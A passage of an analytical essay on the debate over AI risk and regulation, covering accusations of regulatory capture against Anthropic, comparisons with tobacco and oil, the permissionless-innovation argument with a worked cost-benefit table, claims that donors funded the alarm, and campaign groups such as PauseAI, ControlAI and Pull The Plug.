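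David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge of regulatory capture from the opposite political side. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

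Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei gave the company's full reply a week after Sacks's post (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*).

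- Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.
- Anthropic prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal rule in their place, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

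The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since the firm earning $50 million in the example above would pay nothing. It helps a medium-sized challenger less, because a company just above the threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, about 14 times Anthropic's share. But publishing documents probably costs far less than $10 million, so SB 53 is a poor example of a law that only the largest companies can afford. In December, Amodei was in Washington to repair relations with the White House (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

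Sacks and Gebru both use the term "regulatory capture", but Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too many laws, while Gebru thinks the companies want to regulate themselves and avoid existing laws. A company could do some of both, but evidence that it asked for strict, binding rules would support Sacks's charge and weaken Gebru's.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing, by a government agency or an authorised private body, of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or runaway automation of research. This is hard to describe as self-regulation, but a computing threshold exempts small developers and still applies to any newcomer that tries to catch up with the leaders. Those newcomers are the ones Luccioni and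 LaCroix expect to face a barrier.

Karpf criticizes the details of Amodei's September plan. The plan's first step is to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, employee-like access to every leading laboratory. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and argues that an evaluator with a desk in the same office, the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. If the industry's funders matched the salary, Karpf argues, the evaluator would depend on them instead. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

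That objection is about how to make evaluators independent, and a public agency with its own budget could address much of it. In his essay, Amodei calls on governments to require evaluators at other companies. Karpf sees an advantage for Anthropic there too, since rivals would have to copy its existing practices while Anthropic would have to change little. In November Amodei went further and proposed legal speed limits on AI development. These would slow Anthropic down, but they would also make it harder for competitors to overtake the company that Karpf regards as the current leader. Either worry about AI or commercial calculation could lead an executive to propose such limits, so the proposal isn't evidence of which motivated Amodei.

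### The tobacco and oil industries

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared that research on smoking would lead to regulation. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Oil companies later did something similar. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public for years. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the reverse, drawing attention to enormous harms that may come to make documented harms look small. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

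The nuclear comparison can also be used against the advertising claim. If warnings of catastrophe helped to sell dangerous products, some other industry should have discovered this by now. A supporter of the claim could answer that making a reactor more dangerous does not make it more useful, whereas an AI model's ability to find flaws in software makes it valuable both to people who protect software and to criminals.

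The tobacco and oil cases were so damaging because internal documents showed that the companies' public statements contradicted what they knew privately. A comparable scandal in AI would need documents in which executives who warn of extinction in public dismiss it among themselves. Even unsympathetic critics such as Seymour and Karpf think that many of the people giving these warnings believe them.

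AI companies also use the older defence of disputing that their products cause harm. Kayser-Bril cites a March 2026 trial at which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. That case was about social media, however, and Meta has not been among the companies warning of extinction. OpenAI is a better example because it has done both. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in November 2025 OpenAI denied in a California court that ChatGPT had caused a teenager's suicide, blaming misuse of the product. The case is one of a growing number of such lawsuits, which Luccioni and LaCroix cite as proof that ordinary law can be used against AI companies. Almost any company would contest such a claim, and contesting it falls well short of financing doubtful science for decades. Still, it fits Kayser-Bril's picture of a firm that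 speaks freely about future disasters while disputing its responsibility for harm happening now.

### What company leaders have said

The largest companies have not spoken with one voice, and some leaders have changed their advice.

- May 2023: Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable AI models. This was two weeks before the extinction statement.
- June 2023: Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".
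- October 2023: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change.
- May 2025: Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous for America's lead.
- June 2025: Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused Amodei of thinking it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied ever claiming this.
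- January 2026: Amodei warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, in a 19,000-word essay that Semafor summarised.
- September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described a call that was gaining support among the heads of the largest companies.

Nvidia is an awkward case for the claim that talk of extinction is advertising. It sells the chips that most leading AI systems run on, so it gains from almost any belief in AI's power, yet its chief executive mocks the alarm. Bender and Hanna can reply that optimism also sells AI, since boosters and doomers agree that it will be powerful. That may be true, but if reassurance sells AI as well as fear does, the wish to sell does not explain why some executives choose to frighten people.

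The companies' responses to particular bills raise a similar problem for the capture claim. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it looked like a law that large firms should welcome if they want to burden others. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. A critic might answer that companies like to ask for regulation in general but resist particular bills. This would explain Altman's change of position between 2023 and 2025, and it fits Gebru's account of firms that want to avoid liability, but not Sacks's account of a firm that uses fear to get laws passed.

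Many people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, writes from the left and accepts that the industry exaggerates, but points to warnings from independent academics, whistleblowers and officials. Phillips recalls that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a real wolf eventually came. One of the officials, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, sees a danger to the banking system. His warning is not about extinction, so it supports Phillips's wider point that advanced AI is dangerous more than it supports the researcher Jacob Coxon's forecast about the end of the decade. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, likewise told readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid, and called for aggressive regulation.

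Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, so a financial motive for the warning is unlikely. Seymour answers that a sincere resignation can still advertise the company's power. Seymour also asks why Anthropic would let a senior employee, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. If Anthropic had silenced Hubinger, critics would have had a much stronger case for comparing it to tobacco companies. If critics would hold both speech and silence against the company, neither can support their account.

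Fear of extinction has also led politicians to propose laws that the companies would not want. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. The bill would outlaw the product that the leading companies are competing to build, which is hard to reconcile with Bender and colleagues' view that policymakers who take up the subject have fallen for "the narrative of Big Tech".

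## The view that innovation should stay free and the alarm is a funded campaign

People who want innovation to stay free think the bill from Sanders and Casar gets the burden of proof backwards. They want developers to be free to build and sell AI until someone shows that it does harm, and they expect courts and existing laws to deal with most harm after it happens. Many of them also believe that a small network of donors created the public's fear of AI. These two claims are independent, because whether a rule is sensible doesn't depend on whether somebody paid to spread the fear behind it.

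### Who has to prove what

The policy analyst Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, uses the term "permissionless innovation" for generally leaving innovators free to experiment. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must seek government approval before they release something new. He expects the precautionary principle to lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applies the distinction to AI. It favours letting most development go ahead and having governments step in afterwards, for example by making a company compensate people it has harmed.

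Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward’s Epistemology* (2026) distinguishes a mild version of the precautionary principle from a strong one. The mild version holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for doing nothing, which the essay, though hostile to the principle, accepts as almost trivially true. The strong version holds that nobody may introduce a new thing until they have shown that it is safe. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* attacks a Hawaii bill that explicitly adopts the strong version, shifting the burden of proof "to those who want to undertake an innovation". Not everyone who warns about AI goes that far. The 2025 statement on superintelligence applies the strong version to one kind of system, but September's request for independent evaluators requires only the mild one.

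Suppose doctors could use a new general-purpose AI model to save 10,000 lives a year. A compulsory safety review would take two years, so 20,000 people would die waiting. There is a one in ten chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which would kill 100,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Reviewers would find and fix such a flaw half the time. On average, the review would then prevent 5,000 deaths (0.1 × 0.5 × 100,000), a quarter of the number the delay would cause. Immediate release is better under these assumptions, but others can reverse the answer.

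| Change to the assumptions | Deaths prevented by review | Deaths caused by delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 20,000 | Release |
| Review takes three months | 5,000 | 2,500 | Review |
| The flaw would kill 10 million | 500,000 | 20,000 | Review |
| The flaw would kill 10 million, but reviewers find only one in 100 such flaws | 10,000 | 20,000 | Release |

Whether a review is justified depends most on how much damage a flaw can do before people can stop it, and less on the length of the review or the reviewers' skill. If a flaw could kill at most 100,000 people, its probability must exceed 40 per cent to justify a two-year review, but if it could kill up to 10 million, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent.

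Often nobody knows how likely an AI model is to have a flaw, so whether it is released depends on who has the burden of proof. Given the same evidence, the model goes on sale under permissionless innovation, because no regulator can show that it is dangerous, but stays in the laboratory under the strong precautionary principle, because its developer cannot show that it is safe.

Thierer does allow exceptions. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says the case for precaution is stronger when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but a 5 per cent chance of it is not "highly probable". A legislator who insisted on all five conditions would also reject the review in the table's third row, which saves 25 lives for every life lost because of it. Huw Price's rule, that the tolerable probability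 falls as the possible loss grows, would favour precaution in both cases. Defenders of free innovation can rightly reply that nobody has measured the chance of extinction, so any figure is a guess, but this applies to low figures as much as to high ones. Compensation after the event works for faulty products, but it is hard to see how it could work for extinction.

### The price of delay and the record of past alarms

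Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, makes the most forceful case against delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and that stopping such AI from existing is therefore "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. If that is right, a rule that prevents an invention and costs its maker $1 million would cost everyone else $49 million.

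But Nordhaus's estimate is an average across past innovations, and harm can fall on outsiders too. A company that would suffer little of the harm from a disaster may take risks that the public would refuse.

The best precedent for Andreessen's argument comes from medicine. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, recall that after the United States tightened its approval of medicines in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug appear in the news while people who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify. But Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because an official, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the manufacturer for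 more evidence.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the harm of delay, instead of adding a list of enemies that included "sustainability" and "tech ethics". A response in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end. The first question only partly answers Andreessen, because the pause letter was aimed at the most powerful general models, which medical researchers also use.

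Both Andreessen and Thierer cite nuclear power as a warning. Andreessen believes that its opponents invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. Even so, nuclear power grew far more slowly than planners had expected, and it might have replaced a lot of coal, whose smoke kills people every year.

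If most past alarms about technology were wrong, people should start out doubting the present one. In June 2023 Andreessen called the fear of AI another in a long line of moral panics about technology (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Thierer, in a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute, attributes such "dystopian dread" to the way new technologies disrupt established businesses and cultural norms. But the historical record also includes early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol, which were neglected for decades and proved right. It can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one.

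### Start-ups, China and fifty sets of rules

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the argument about regulatory capture into a political programme. They describe large companies that were once start-ups and now want laws that "pull the rope ladder up behind them". Matt Perault, who works on AI policy for their firm, told Lawfare that the burden of compliance costs is unequal. Andreessen divides supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The terms come from campaigns to restrict alcohol sales, which religious groups supported on principle and illegal sellers supported because the restrictions brought them business. In July 2023 he said that the Bootleggers had co-opted genuine concerns (Fortune, 2023).

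Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* replies that consumer protection would hurt Andreessen Horowitz's own investments. The agenda gives this criticism some support, because its list of threats to start-ups includes a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which the two investors say would kill venture capital, their own industry. The point about compliance costs is valid regardless of who makes it, but it supports exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 does, at least as well as it supports having no rule.

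The argument about China has been prominent in White House policy. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". President Donald Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. The administration has taken the same position abroad. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported that a White House official said Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

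In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected any form of "robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". The two versions describe different policies, because someone who opposes globalist regulation could still support strict American laws.

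The race with China is a reason to avoid rules only if the rules would slow American companies enough that they lost their lead, and China would not slow down too. If China would release an equally dangerous model anyway, an American review might prevent few deaths, as in the last row of the table. However, China has its own rules for generative AI and for the algorithms that recommend content. At the same talks in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That may be only diplomacy, but an agreement that each side could verify would remove much of the race argument against rules. The Trump administration also restricts innovation when it sees a danger. Days before the speech, it had extended licensing, which requires permission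 in advance, to more exports of advanced AI chips.

The other target is regulation by American states. In his order, Trump complains that "50 different regulatory regimes" are especially hard on start-ups and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to give false answers. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also asked for a proposal to Congress for federal law to override state laws (preemption), except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* traces the policy from the AI Action Plan of July 2025 through this order to the legislative framework of March 2026. When it released the framework, the White House said that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and leadership in the AI race, FedScoop reported.

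The R Street Institute wants uniform AI rules, but its main complaint is about how much regulation there is, whichever government writes it. Fifty conflicting rulebooks would be a real burden, but a strict federal law would remove that burden as well as a lenient one would. The institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praises the White House framework for opposing any new federal body to regulate AI, and condemns a 291-page national bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as "regulate-first". Its *The high price of regulating AI* objects to state laws because they impose broad duties, where Thierer would prefer specific laws against specific abuses.

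### The claim that donors manufactured the alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology coverage, has made the most detailed case that the alarm comes from a funded network. The network centres on two overlapping movements. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of their richest donors have made AI risk a priority. The rationality movement grew up around the forum LessWrong and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt credits three donors with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt asks journalists who report a warning to say who is giving it, what ideas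 shaped it and who pays for the work.

David Sacks, then a White House adviser, took the claim further in November 2025, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He pointed to polling in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

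Part of this view is well supported. The donors are real, and VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* described links from effective altruism to Anthropic, the RAND Corporation and congressional staff. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, so they could profit from rules that favoured the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written that the site's ideas heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

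Donors manufactured the alarm, however, only if it would have been much weaker without their money. The word "propaganda" also suggests that the people they pay do not believe what they say, or that what they say is false. A grant does not prove any of this. Donors usually look for people who already agree with them, so a grant can help spread a sincere belief without creating it.

The idea is older than the grants. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Weiss-Blatt herself writes that Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and her earlier Techdirt article, *2023*, dates effective altruist funding from 2014. But Hinton and Bengio did not become prominent voices of alarm until 2023, after nine years of grants. Donors therefore did not invent the idea, but it might not have become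 as well known without them.

A post on a forum for effective altruists offers some evidence that the alarm is sincere. It was written by lukeprog, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was then the main channel for Moskovitz's giving. In it, lukeprog reported believing since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses most of their power, but added that weighing other people's opinions leads to a more agnostic conclusion. This is self-reported, but a propagandist would have little reason to add that qualification. The post also credits most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, which supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that the network influences policy, but not Sacks's claim that it turned the public against AI.

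Sacks's polling is weak evidence of a funded campaign. The same survey put Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36, and American donors' spending would have to account for those figures too. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors' spending had caused the public's fear, people would probably worry about the same dangers as the donors.

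People who want less regulation also have funders. Sacks had recently launched an AI super PAC when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported his complaint in April 2026, and Andreessen and Horowitz promised to fight for start-ups "with all of our resources". A journalist who put Weiss-Blatt's questions to Andreessen would learn that he invests in AI, believes in free markets and has a venture capital firm behind him. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make him wrong about drug lag.

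### Whose expertise counts

Andreessen's manifesto counts the "credentialed expert worldview" among its enemies and praises people who challenge experts. Weiss-Blatt (2026) puts more weight on credentials, complaining in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that a documentary set the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom the article introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Asking about credentials is reasonable, but by that standard Hinton and Bengio deserve a hearing too.

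Even experts who agreed on every fact about AI could not settle whether it should be free by default. In the numerical example, computer scientists might estimate the chance of a flaw and doctors the number of lives saved, but neither group's expertise could settle whether it is worse for an official to allow a dangerous model or to keep a useful one from patients. Permissionless innovation is a policy, and its defenders need a value judgement, as supporters of a ban do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), though itself wary of hasty legislation, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that regulation versus innovation is a "false choice".

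### The word "doomer"

Critics of the alarm apply the word "doomer" to people with very different beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent thinks humanity will very probably survive, and may want only safety tests. Using one word for both lets a critic answer the more moderate person by quoting Yudkowsky. Weiss-Blatt does something close to this in a Freethink article, saying that "doomsayers" want to stop AI by any means necessary and then discussing burning down laboratories and bombing data centres. Few signatories of the open letters have proposed anything like that.

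The word "doomer" also turns a claim about machines into a description of someone's temperament, though the forecast still needs an answer. Similar labels predate the current argument. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a summary of a study of British and American policymaking, complained that some policymakers presented precaution about technology as "luddism". The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on a fellowship that pays the salaries of reporters covering AI, combines the label with a sum of money, which suggests that the pessimism is also paid for.

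Weiss-Blatt says that doomers have learned to talk about national security and "catastrophic dual-use" technology instead of extinction. Some campaigners may well have changed their language for tactical reasons. But a person who had simply become more worried about cyberattacks than about superintelligence would sound the same and still be called a doomer, which can make the accusation impossible to disprove.

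## The view that the public should decide, and the campaigns on the ground

Many people who campaign against AI companies never mention doom, though critics call almost anyone who does so a "doomer". Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a protest in London on 5 December 2026, invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Its complaints include surveillance and the theft of copyright, but not extinction. Two weeks before that protest, the campaign group PauseAI had led a march through London to demand a halt to the most advanced AI, which its members fear could kill everyone. PauseAI takes the scientists' warning to streets and parliaments, while Pull The Plug objects mainly to who controls AI and wants citizens to decide.

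### Taking the scientists' warning to the street

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023, soon after the letter that called for a six-month pause. It wants an international agreement to stop development of the most powerful systems until they are safe and under democratic control. Volunteers do much of the work. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to hand out leaflets, give talks and help organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In mid-September 2026 campaigners took an extinction warning by Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, to the prime minister's door, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

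The crowds are still small. PauseAI called its London rally of 21 November its largest yet and put attendance at about 1,000, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report on the same weekend by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the figure as "hundreds". In Germany, where PauseAI has 15 local groups, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) also reports quieter work, including contact with more than 100 offices in the German parliament since January.

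ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti started in 2023, concentrates on the quieter work of lobbying lawmakers. It wants a ban on superintelligent AI rather than a pause. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024 and has helped tens of thousands of people write to their representatives. It lists over 125 British lawmakers as supporters, under a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament.

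On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. He used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and bills of this kind very rarely pass without government help. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI had its exact demand debated in Parliament but did not get a commitment from the government.

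StopAI uses civil disobedience. It demands a permanent, international ban on developing AI, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, moved from Seattle to the San Francisco area to found the group in 2024. Most of its core members once shared a house in Oakland, and about 20 people came to a press conference it held in June 2026. On 22 February 2025, members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who took part, began a seven-day jail term for this on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

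### Campaigns about who controls AI

Pull The Plug calls itself a non-violent grassroots movement of ordinary people. In *Let People Control AI*, the group asks the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever they decide. On 5 December, hundreds of people joined a march it organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front.

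The American group Irreplaceable has more established backers. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched it in August 2026. It wants a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules. On 20 October it held walkouts in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people joined the walkout outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

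Other campaigns grew out of a particular injury:

- Musicians and artists want a say over the use of their work. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest against a British plan to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners objected. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how mockery of AI-made images online has since turned into organised campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control.
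- Parents want protection for children. In September 2025 Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, who had each lost a teenage son to suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, testified to a US Senate subcommittee.
- People who live near proposed data centres want to stop them, and in November 2026 they won nearly every local ballot on the question.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two super PACs, try to turn such anger into votes against politicians they regard as too close to the AI industry. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance draws support from two teachers' and professors' unions and from employees of AI companies, while Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. In the 2026 midterms most of their targets were Republicans, though Guardrails Alliance also opposed a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. Its stated goal is "to make AI money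 politically toxic", which is awkward for a group that takes money from AI companies' employees, though it could reply that an employee's donation doesn't buy influence for the employer.

### What experts cannot settle

Supporters of public control can accept every estimate the scientists make and still say that citizens should decide. Suppose economists agree that a new AI system would make its owners and customers £13 billion a year better off, and that 100,000 workers would lose jobs paying £30,000 a year, a total loss of £3 billion a year. The winners could compensate the workers in full and still be £10 billion better off, so the system would pass a test economists often use for whether a change is efficient. But the test does not require the winners to pay that compensation. Whether to go ahead without it is a question about fairness, on which an economist's opinion counts for no more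 than any other citizen's.

The argument also applies to extinction. If computer scientists all put the risk from some system at 1 per cent, shareholders and everyone else would face the same chance of dying, but shareholders would receive far more of the gains. Someone who owns no shares could refuse a gamble that a shareholder would take, without either being wrong about the facts.

Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, quotes Sam Altman telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI. Koebler takes the remark as the belief of oligarchs who expect everyone else to suffer in silence. That reading is harsh, since nearly everyone accepts some bad things in return for cars or medicines. Koebler has a better point about who decides. Altman's expertise may help him predict the bad things, but it gives him no special right to accept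 them for other people.

Defenders of free innovation can answer that the public already decides, by buying AI products or not buying them. This is a reasonable answer for customers, but not for a family living beside a data centre or an illustrator whose pictures a company used for training, because they are made worse off without having bought anything.

The citizens' assembly that Pull The Plug proposes works roughly like a jury. Organisers choose people by lot so that they resemble the population, experts and interested parties give evidence, and the members discuss it and vote on recommendations. In Ireland an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that abortion should be legal in far more cases, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The Irish assembly only gave advice, but Pull The Plug wants binding decisions. In Britain a promise to follow an assembly's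 decisions would be only a political commitment, since Parliament can always change the law.

Choosing citizens by lot also answers the objection that a few hundred marchers don't represent the public. People who spend a Saturday protesting about AI probably feel more strongly about it than their neighbours, so an assembly might disagree with the campaigners who asked for it.

Two other difficulties are harder to remove. The first is that somebody has to choose the experts who brief the assembly, and members who heard only Geoffrey Hinton would get a very different picture from members who heard only Yann LeCun. The dispute over who speaks for expert knowledge would then become a dispute over which witnesses to call. The second is that a British assembly could decide how hospitals use AI or where data centres go, but not what companies train in California. If one of those systems escaped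 control, Britons would be in danger whatever the assembly had decided.

For that reason, groups that fear extinction want a treaty. Unlike Pull The Plug, they also have to decide whether they would accept the result if citizens heard all the evidence and voted to carry on. PauseAI asks for both safety and democratic control, so a vote alone would not meet its demand. Someone who consistently believes the public should decide would have to accept the result.

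### Two campaign texts

ControlAI's home page opens with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Directly below, the group says prohibiting superintelligent AI can prevent this. Under Entman's definition of a frame, the problem is extinction, the cause is the development of superintelligent AI and the remedy is a ban.

ControlAI's headline resembles the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but it changes a claim about priorities into one about the size of the risk. ControlAI then immediately calls for a policy that many who signed the 2023 statement never endorsed. The statement's signatories include the heads of three companies that are still competing to build what ControlAI wants to outlaw.

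ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This definition almost implies that nobody could control such a system against its will. It is still an open question whether anyone can build one, and whether it could arrive before 2030, as ControlAI says. Readers most need to know how far experts agree on these two questions.

Pull The Plug also mentions experts, but gives them a smaller role. It wants "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts, to make binding decisions", and it argues that "We all know best what role we want AI to play in our lives." It sees the problem as "Big Tech's undemocratic control", which it treats as something best understood by the people who live with the results. The argument is sound about what people want, since nobody knows that better than they do, but it is weaker for factual claims. For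 example, the group says that AI has done "massive damage to the environment", but a resident who knows that the river is low may not know whether a data centre or a dry summer is to blame.

First-hand knowledge is still a kind of expertise, and one that computer scientists often lack. A teacher can see what pupils stop learning when a chatbot writes their essays, and an illustrator knows which commissions have disappeared. But nobody has first-hand knowledge of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so campaigners who warn of human extinction from AI have to rely on other people's authority. StopAI's members often cite Hinton's estimate of the risk. PauseAI Deutschland points to an appeal signed by 153 professors, including Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Scholze's name makes the appeal harder to dismiss, but his expertise is in geometry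 and number theory, not AI. A marcher in London told Anadolu that he knew the danger sounded crazy, like science fiction, but that many experts were warning about it.

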